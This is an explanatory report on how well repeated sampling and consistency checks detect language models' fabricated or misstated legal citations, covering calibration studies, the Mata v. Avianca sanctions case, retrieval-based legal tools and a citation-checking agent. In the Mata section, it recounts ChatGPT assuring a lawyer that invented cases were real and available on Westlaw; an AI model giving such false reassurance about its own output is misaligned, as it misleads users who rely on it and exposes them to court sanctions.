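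$$\pi \;\geq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\left[\text{response}^{(1)} \neq \text{response}^{(2)}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two responses contradict each other and 0 if they don't. The paper's text puts the bound at 59% for core legal questions and 63% for central holdings. The results for individual models and courts range from 57% to 96% for core legal questions and from 60% to 95% for holdings:

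| Contradictions about the central holding | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 87% | 73% |
| PaLM 2 | 78% | 95% | 93% |
| Llama 2 | 92% | 95% | 84% |

The formula claims too much if $\pi$ means the chance that a single answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right holding 80% of the time and the same wrong one 20% of the time. Two answers will contradict each other 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$), although only 20% of answers are wrong. A contradiction shows that at least one of two answers is wrong, and a pair has two chances to contain an error. If a share $C$ of the pairs contradict, the share of single answers that are wrong must be at least

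$$1-\sqrt{1-C}$$

For GPT-4's answers about Supreme Court holdings, this lowers the bound from 60% to 37%. A contradiction rate of 95% gives a bound of 78%. The models still did very badly, but the published percentages are best read as the share of questions on which at least one of two answers was wrong.

The bound also depends on how well contradictions are detected. The researchers used GPT-4 to detect them and compared its labels with those of two of the authors on 100 queries. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 between GPT-4 and one author, 0.77 between GPT-4 and the other, and 0.79 between the two authors.

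Their examples show how much judgement the labels involve. One answer about *Gunther v. Liverpool and London and Globe Insurance Company* said the primary holding concerned how much an insurer owes for a lost ship, and the other said it concerned when a foreign insurance company may sue in federal court. GPT-4 called these inconsistent because they dealt with different issues. A single opinion could decide both points, so the answers conflict only because each was given as the primary holding. For a case about a Serbian Orthodox diocese, GPT-4 judged two answers consistent although one covered only the appointment and removal of clergy and the other covered church doctrine and governance in general.

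A model can also get a low contradiction rate, or even zero, by giving the same wrong answer every time. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 contradicted itself in only 8% of cases, far less than on any other question of this kind. Dahl and colleagues say this is because it tended to answer that the litigation ended there. But the Supreme Court often sends a case back to a lower court, where it continues.

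### Whether consistent answers were more often right

For the questions with recorded answers, the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy directly. They took each model's answer at temperature zero, drew ten more at temperature 1, and used the share that matched the first answer as its confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, before and after correcting the scores with Platt scaling:

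| Model | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

Before scaling, every model was overconfident, which here means that it repeated its answers more often than they were right. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so its wrong answers were more likely to recur when someone repeated the question. Scaling nearly removed Llama 2's calibration error, but only by giving all its answers a confidence below 30%. Those scores were accurate because the model was nearly always wrong, but they give a user little help in finding the right answers.

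The combined figures hide large differences between types of question. The table below covers cases from the courts of appeals, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Wrong citation | ECE, citation | Wrong author | ECE, author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 0.143 | 95% | 0.349 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 0.073 | 97% | 0.094 |
| PaLM 2 | 100% | 0.004 | 99% | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 | 99.9% | 0.036 | 99% | 0.583 |

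When nearly every answer is wrong, the calibration error is roughly the average share of samples that repeat the answer. PaLM 2 invented a volume and page for nearly every case but almost never repeated them across samples. Llama 2 named the right judge for fewer than 1% of the cases, yet about 59% of its samples named the same judge as its first answer.

The models probably repeated judges more because there are fewer to choose from and some are famous. For Supreme Court cases, all four models named a few justices far more often than those justices wrote opinions. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, the author of the well-known *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is remembered mainly for his dissents. GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court cases, yet on average about 64% of its samples matched its first answer. Similarly, GPT-4 kept naming the same real authors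 for invented textbook titles.

These results support asking for a suspicious case's volume and page instead of its judge, since invented numbers are less likely to repeat. But every case in this part of the study was real, and a consistency check based on page numbers would have flagged almost all of PaLM 2's answers about appeals decisions. GPT-4 would have done little better, because it gave the right citation for only about 2% of those decisions and declined to answer for 25%. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 was right about 28% of the time.

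The models made fewer errors on well-known cases. For three of them, the error rate on Supreme Court cases fell sharply only for the most prominent tenth, measured by how central a case is in the network of citations between opinions. As with scholarly papers, inconsistent answers are therefore stronger evidence that a case is made up when it is supposedly a landmark than when it is obscure.

Consistency may be better calibrated in other fields and on newer models. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested up to 20 models on scientific questions that required reasoning, and found that only one of four confidence measures, consistency of the final answer, was well calibrated. This result may not carry over to citations, because a page number has to be memorised, while the answer to a scientific question can often be worked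 out from general knowledge.

### Asking whether a case exists

The models did best when the researchers asked whether a case was real, but all the cases in the main test were real, so a model could get a perfect score by always saying yes. Dahl and colleagues therefore added up to 1,000 fake cases for each level of court, with invented parties and a citation in the right format. One was *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. Each cell in the table gives the share of real cases that a model accepted, followed by the share of fake ones:

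| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% / 0% | 76% / 3% | 83% / 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6% / 66% | 99.7% / 80% | 99.9% / 97% |
| PaLM 2 | 95% / 17% | 98% / 67% | 98% / 71% |
| Llama 2 | 70% / 0% | 84% / 0% | 76% / 0% |

GPT-3.5 answered yes to almost everything. Its calibration error on the real cases was at most 0.008, but only because it consistently answered yes and yes was always correct. On fake district court cases, the same pattern would make nearly every answer wrong, and repeating the question would probably produce more wrong answers.

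Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias, towards denying that any case exists. That fits Llama 2's behaviour under a different prompt with three worked examples, where it rejected all 15,000 real cases. The last example in the Supreme Court version was a fake case with the answer "No", which Llama 2 may have copied. But a general bias towards "no" doesn't explain the table, in which both models accepted most of the real cases and hardly any fake ones.

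The fake cases may have been too easy to spot, because the real ones were spread over many decades and a party called SolarFlare Technologies would look out of place among them. A case invented by a chatbot to fit a particular argument, like *Varghese*, could be harder to recognise. Even so, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, so a direct query can be informative on some models and nearly worthless on others.

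An indirect query has a different weakness, because it implies that the case exists. The researchers tested a similar kind of false premise by asking what a named judge had argued in dissent when that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 supplied an argument for 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals cases, and PaLM 2 did so for at least 98% of both. Llama 2 almost never did, but it often rejected the question by falsely stating that the case or the judge did not exist.

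When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time and PaLM 2 always did. A single answer that gives a year is therefore not evidence that the Court overruled the case.

### How many consistent answers were false

The two-sample test can't measure how often consistent answers are wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) incidentally provide evidence on this in *Who Checks the Citations?*. To build a benchmark for citation-checking tools, they needed examples of real cases whose holdings a model had misstated, and they took these from the central-holding answers that the 2024 study had published.

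That dataset contains 1,494 entries about 300 cases. Each entry has two answers from one model and a label that depends only on whether the two are consistent. Liu and colleagues kept one entry per case, favouring those labelled consistent to get a more even mix of good and bad examples. This left 115 entries labelled consistent and 185 labelled inconsistent. They then checked the first answer in each of these entries against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and confirmed only 42 of the 300 as correct.

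Even if all 42 correct answers were among the 115 that passed, the other 73 were consistent and false. That is 63% of the answers that passed the test. The paper gives the counts but not this percentage, which follows from them by subtraction:

| Result of the two-sample test | Entries | Correct on Westlaw | False on Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 115 | At most 42 | At least 73 |
| Contradictory | 185 | The rest of the 42, if any | At most 185 |

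The true number of consistent but false answers may be higher than 73. When two answers contradict each other, the first may be correct, so some of the 42 could belong in the second row. Each one that does would mean one more false answer in the first row.

The test may still have been a good detector by the usual measure, AUROC. If all 42 correct answers passed, the test flagged 185 of the 258 false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. But because only 14% of all the answers were correct, an answer that passed would still have been more likely false than true, with a 37% chance of being correct.

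The 63% figure comes from a selected subset and may not hold for all the answers that passed. In the original study, about 17.5% of the pairs of answers about holdings were consistent, averaged over the four models and three levels of court, compared with 38% in the subset. If several models gave consistent answers about a famous case, the subset included only one of those answers. Models are more often right about famous cases, so the share of consistent answers that were false could be lower in the full dataset.

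Two samples are also a weak test. Five or ten samples would probably have caught many of the 73, but they would have flagged more of the correct answers.

Holdings are also easier to repeat than page numbers, because the parties' names often suggest what a case was about. The judging model allows differences in scope, so two guesses at a holding are more likely to count as consistent.

The errors in the recheck concern what real cases decided, so they are misrepresented sources and don't show how often a model repeats a citation to a nonexistent case. Because of these errors, a lawyer who asks a model twice what a case held, and gets the same answer, still has to read the opinion. A model can help if it has the text. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) found that the best models judged claims about an opinion with up to 97% accuracy when given the full opinion.

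### Repeated legal questions on later models

Some disagreement among a model's answers has nothing to do with missing knowledge. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. Each question summarised the facts and the best arguments for both sides, with the names changed so that a model could not simply recall the case, and asked which party should win. The researchers put every question to three models 20 times at temperature zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest:

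| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, where in theory they should be identical. The computers that run the model may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the probabilities. The models in this test wrote out a long analysis before choosing a party, so a change to one word near the beginning could lead to a different conclusion. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

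A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the same arguments differently each time. Such disagreement suggests that the law is open to argument, which a lawyer would want to know, but it is weak evidence of an error.

Consistency did not indicate correctness either. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 89.4% of the questions, but it agreed with the court only slightly more often than chance. These figures imply that it picked the losing party every time on at least two in five of the questions it answered consistently. Calling those answers wrong is imprecise, since a dissenting judge had also picked the losing party.

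All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Most of the instability therefore seems specific to each model rather than a result of question difficulty, which should have made the models unstable on the same questions. A consistency check in law is safest on questions with one recorded answer, such as a page number, because two different answers can't both be defensible.

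More recent models still commit to a wrong authority when no right one is available. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with CaseHOLD, a dataset built from passages in which a court cites a case and states its holding in parentheses. Each question removes the holding and offers five to choose from. Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

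When the correct holding was missing, six chatbot-style models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of cases. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.8 Flash and highest for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six. Each model answered only once, at temperature zero, so the test doesn't show whether repeated answers would have varied. But the models sometimes agreed on a wrong holding. In one example, the passage cites *In re Bernal* on whether a court should provide a remedy that would have been better for the appellant in hindsight. All six models chose the same wrong holding, about remedies that a party had not sought in time.

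Demir also tested "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions with no right one, but it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was present. All six chatbot-style models made that second error less than 8% of the time. Requiring a decision model to agree before accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash halved Gemini's wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

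Few detectors have been designed for legal questions. *Detecting and Understanding Hallucinations in Legal Language Models* (Dang, 2025) proposes one that combines semantic entropy with signals from inside the model, and tests it on questions about commercial contracts. The detector is meant to work from a single answer, so it wouldn't need repeated sampling. However, captions in the thesis describe some of its legal test results as "fictional", "hypothetical" or based on "fabricated data", so its figures can't show whether the method works.

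## Sampling checks in legal practice

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit on claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how he looked for support for this argument.

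Schwartz's firm had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to argue the point, and it gave a general answer without citing any cases. When he asked for case law and specific holdings, it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document and filed it on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the decisions it cited.

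Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts, including six from decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases it had provided were fake. It replied that the cases were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In one affidavit, he implied that the answers had reassured him before he and LoDuca submitted the cases. In a later declaration, he said that he asked only after the court had raised the possibility of sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake.

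His question was a direct query, and his reference to "the other cases you provided" suggests that he asked it in the same chat that had produced those cases. Repeating it in new sessions would probably not have helped. In tests by Dahl and colleagues, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, accepted 80% of invented appeals court cases as real. Asking several times for the case's volume and first page would have been more likely to expose the fabrication.

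Schwartz already had stronger evidence, because he had searched for *Varghese* and found nothing. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. Neither explanation fits a citation to the Federal Reporter, which prints published decisions.

### How many filings contain fabrications

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

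Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The total therefore leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

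Part of the decline may reflect delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Adding the four quarterly figures gives 2,102, 232 short of the November total. Charlotin probably found those older decisions later, so the counts for recent quarters are likely to rise too.

The type of error may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a February 2026 opinion in which the Fifth Circuit said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. But fabricated cases were still the most common type that spring. In a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 40 of the 50 most recent entries list at least one fabricated case, and six list only false quotations or misrepresented cases.

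### Legal drafting with eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues, the Princeton team that rechecked the case holdings, also tested whether newer models fabricate fewer legal citations. They wrote 92 prompts asking for documents like those in which courts had found fabrications. They gave the prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the team checked on Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of court decisions.

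A citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name. A real case cited for a claim it doesn't support counted as correct, so the rates are lower bounds on the overall rate of citation errors.

The table adds two calculations to their results. The first is the chance that at least one of a document's 20 citations is hallucinated, if errors are independent. The second is the share of warnings that would be right if a check caught 80% of hallucinated citations and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones, as in the earlier example.

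| Model | Hallucinated citations | At least one in 20 | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 99.7% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% | 36% |

GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than the best GPT-4o version. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. Other decisions had cited the median case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the median case from one version of GPT-4o. Consistency checks are less reliable for less famous cases.

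GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the experiment does not cover models released in 2026. Hicks describes newer research by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. In its tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cases in these examples are real, so checking whether they exist would not reveal the problem.

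### Five types of citation error

Liu and colleagues divide citation errors into five types, based on what courts have found in filings. Repeated sampling is more useful for detecting some types than others.

A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which doesn't exist. Sampling helps most with nonexistent cases like this, because invented volume and page numbers often vary between samples.

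A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. If a model, sampled repeatedly, consistently gives a different citation from the one in the filing, the filing is probably wrong. But this check requires a model that has memorised the right citation. Otherwise, its answers could vary even when the number in the filing is correct, because a Westlaw number, like a DOI, is almost impossible to guess.

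**Wrong page.** The citation names the right case, but the quoted or described passage isn't on the cited page. One example in the team's test data changes page 514 to 511. Sampling is unlikely to help, since a model is unlikely to have memorised which page a sentence appears on, and its answers would probably vary for correct page references too.

A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence about courts' inherent powers that isn't in the opinion. You could check for this kind of misquotation by asking a model several times to complete the quotation, but it would probably recall only famous passages reliably. You would also need to compare the answers word for word, because a method that groups answers by meaning would miss small changes in wording. In one of the team's examples, "falls within" becomes "resides within", and such a method would treat the two versions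 as the same.

A lawyer misrepresented the holding of *Blackwell v. Eskin* by citing it for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must prove, which the opinion doesn't discuss. Contradictory sampled answers about a holding are a reason to read the case, but consistent ones are only weak evidence that the model has described it correctly, as the Princeton recheck showed.

Correcting one type of error can leave another behind. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had revised a brief with AI and not checked the citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so a check for misquotations would have missed the remaining errors.

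### Tools that retrieve documents first

Many legal research tools search a database for documents that seem relevant, add them to the prompt and have a language model write an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If a user asks for the year of the decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, a RAG tool can find the case and copy the year from its record, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers from memory.

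When a model searches for documents before answering, its samples can agree because the retrieved text is clear, even if the search found the wrong case. Repeating a question word for word will usually return the same documents, so every answer draws on the same text. If the search returns an overruled decision, every sample may give the same outdated rule, even if the model's answers from memory would have varied.

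Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, stated the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The tool linked to a real decision that described the old standard and had not been overturned. A lookup would have confirmed that the decision existed, and repeated samples could easily have agreed on the outdated rule.

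Rewording the question can make the samples less dependent on one text, since the search may then return different documents. If two searches lead to different rules, you need to read the cases to find out which applies. You can also ask a model without retrieval, but its training data may also be out of date.

Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools 202 legal questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it answered without retrieving documents.

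A low hallucination rate didn't always make a tool useful. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, but Ask Practical Law AI answered only 19% accurately, because it gave incomplete answers to 62%. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

Many of the errors were misreadings of real cases. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it attributed a company's announcement to the court whose opinion described it. If an opinion's wording is easy to misread, a model could misread it the same way in every sample. Magesh and colleagues considered self-checking methods, including SelfCheckGPT, unsuitable for grading these answers because an expert has to judge whether an answer follows the governing authority.

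The tools have changed since 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the problem persists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals court decision, as an example of errors from retrieval-based tools. Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include lawyers who cited fabricated cases in filings and were listed as using CoCounsel, a legal AI assistant, or LexisNexis products. These entries don't show whether the search failed or the model didn't use the results.

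### Who can run a sampling check

Someone who drafts a filing with AI knows which model they used and what they asked, so they can repeat the request or ask about each citation in new sessions. Asking about one citation at a time is better than generating the whole argument again, because two sound drafts can differ a lot. In *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024) compared machine-written legal paragraphs with the originals from court opinions and found that some differences were acceptable. For example, one version may list several cases for a single point, while another discusses each case separately.

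Judges and opposing lawyers have only the filing and usually don't know which model or prompt produced it, so they can't draw new samples from the same source. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that need access to the original generation process, such as SelfCheckGPT, from methods that work on the finished text.

A judge could still ask a second model for the first page of each cited case, but this check would flag many real cases that the model can't recall. In *Mata*, the court and Avianca's lawyers needed only a search to establish that they couldn't find the cases.

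If the drafter doesn't check the citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. Several courts have objected that these people are badly placed to do it. Lawyers who file fabricated citations often say they lacked the time to check them.

People representing themselves often can't pay for Westlaw, but they can look up many cases for free instead of relying on sampling, which would mean questioning a free chatbot repeatedly. Hicks describes CourtListener's Citation Lookup, which takes a user to the case for one citation at a time. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations.

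Looking up citations on CourtListener leaves gaps that sampling is unlikely to fill. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeals briefs and found that 2,854, about 10%, were not on the site. Most of these were Westlaw or LexisNexis numbers, which are hard for a model to recall.

The form of the citation matters when a lookup fails. Schwartz's theory that *Varghese* might be hard to access would have been reasonable for a case cited by Westlaw number, but it made little sense for one cited to the Federal Reporter.

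### An agent that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also built a test for programs that check finished filings. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and inserted errors into half of them. They added the 300 rechecked holdings and used 390 of the resulting 1,300 entries for testing.

Their best system was an agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next. It keeps a record of which citations, quotations and holdings seem correct, false or unresolved. At each step, it can search a legal database, search the web or look through an opinion it has already found, then update the record with the result. It stops after at most 30 steps.

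With GPT-5 as the model, the agent caught 82.8% of the errors, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5 without the tools. Its precision was 47.6%, so slightly more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give the share caught for each type:

| Error | Caught by the GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% |
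| Mismatched name | 97.1% |
| Misrepresented holding | 84.0% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases may be too optimistic. The researchers created these errors by changing the volume, reporter or page to an implausible value, while a chatbot usually invents plausible ones. The agent scored low on wrong pages because free databases often lack the official page numbers it needed to check the citation.

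The precision would probably be much lower on ordinary filings. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contain an error. If the test entries had the same error rate, the agent wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the sound citations. On a brief in which 7% of the citations were wrong, only about one warning in six would be right. This estimate is rough because the researchers scored passages of text, not whole citations.

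Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test set contained 129 genuine citations that its lookup couldn't find. GPT-5 flagged 24.0% of them as false, and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 did better because it searched for other sources before deciding, and it confirmed 24 of the citations this way. It left 60 unresolved, which is more useful to a reader than wrongly flagging them as false.

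The agent also ran out of steps on 36.7% of the excerpts, partly because it repeated searches that had already failed. The median excerpt has only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. Even so, the agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers made before AI drafting was common. One brief cited volume 216 of the Federal Reporter for a case in volume 276.

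### What courts require of filers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a filing to a federal court, with or without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

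Castel sanctioned Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. LoDuca had checked the document only for style, and both men stood by the cases even after Avianca and the court had questioned the citations. Castel indicated that an early admission would have made a large difference. ChatGPT's assurances did not help Schwartz, and his conflicting accounts of them became part of the evidence of bad faith.

Some courts have added more specific duties. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A consistency check can't verify that an authority exists or that it is cited accurately.

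Access to the law also affects what a court can reasonably expect. Liu and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that considered "a simple search on CanLII", a free database covering all Canadian jurisdictions, enough to check whether a case exists. The United States has no equivalent with complete coverage, and the researchers recommend that American courts give self-represented people better access to decisions and clearer instructions for checking citations.

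The penalties can be severe. In April 2026, the Supreme Court of Alabama dealt with a lawyer's filing that contained five fabricated cases and three false quotations. Charlotin's database lists a $17,200 payment, a restriction on further filings and a referral to the bar. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI.

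A lawyer who relied only on repeated sampling would have trouble showing a reasonable inquiry, because a free lookup can often settle whether a case exists. Sampling could even count against a lawyer who got five different page numbers for a case and cited it anyway. That lawyer would have ignored a warning, much as Schwartz did when he searched for *Varghese* and found nothing.
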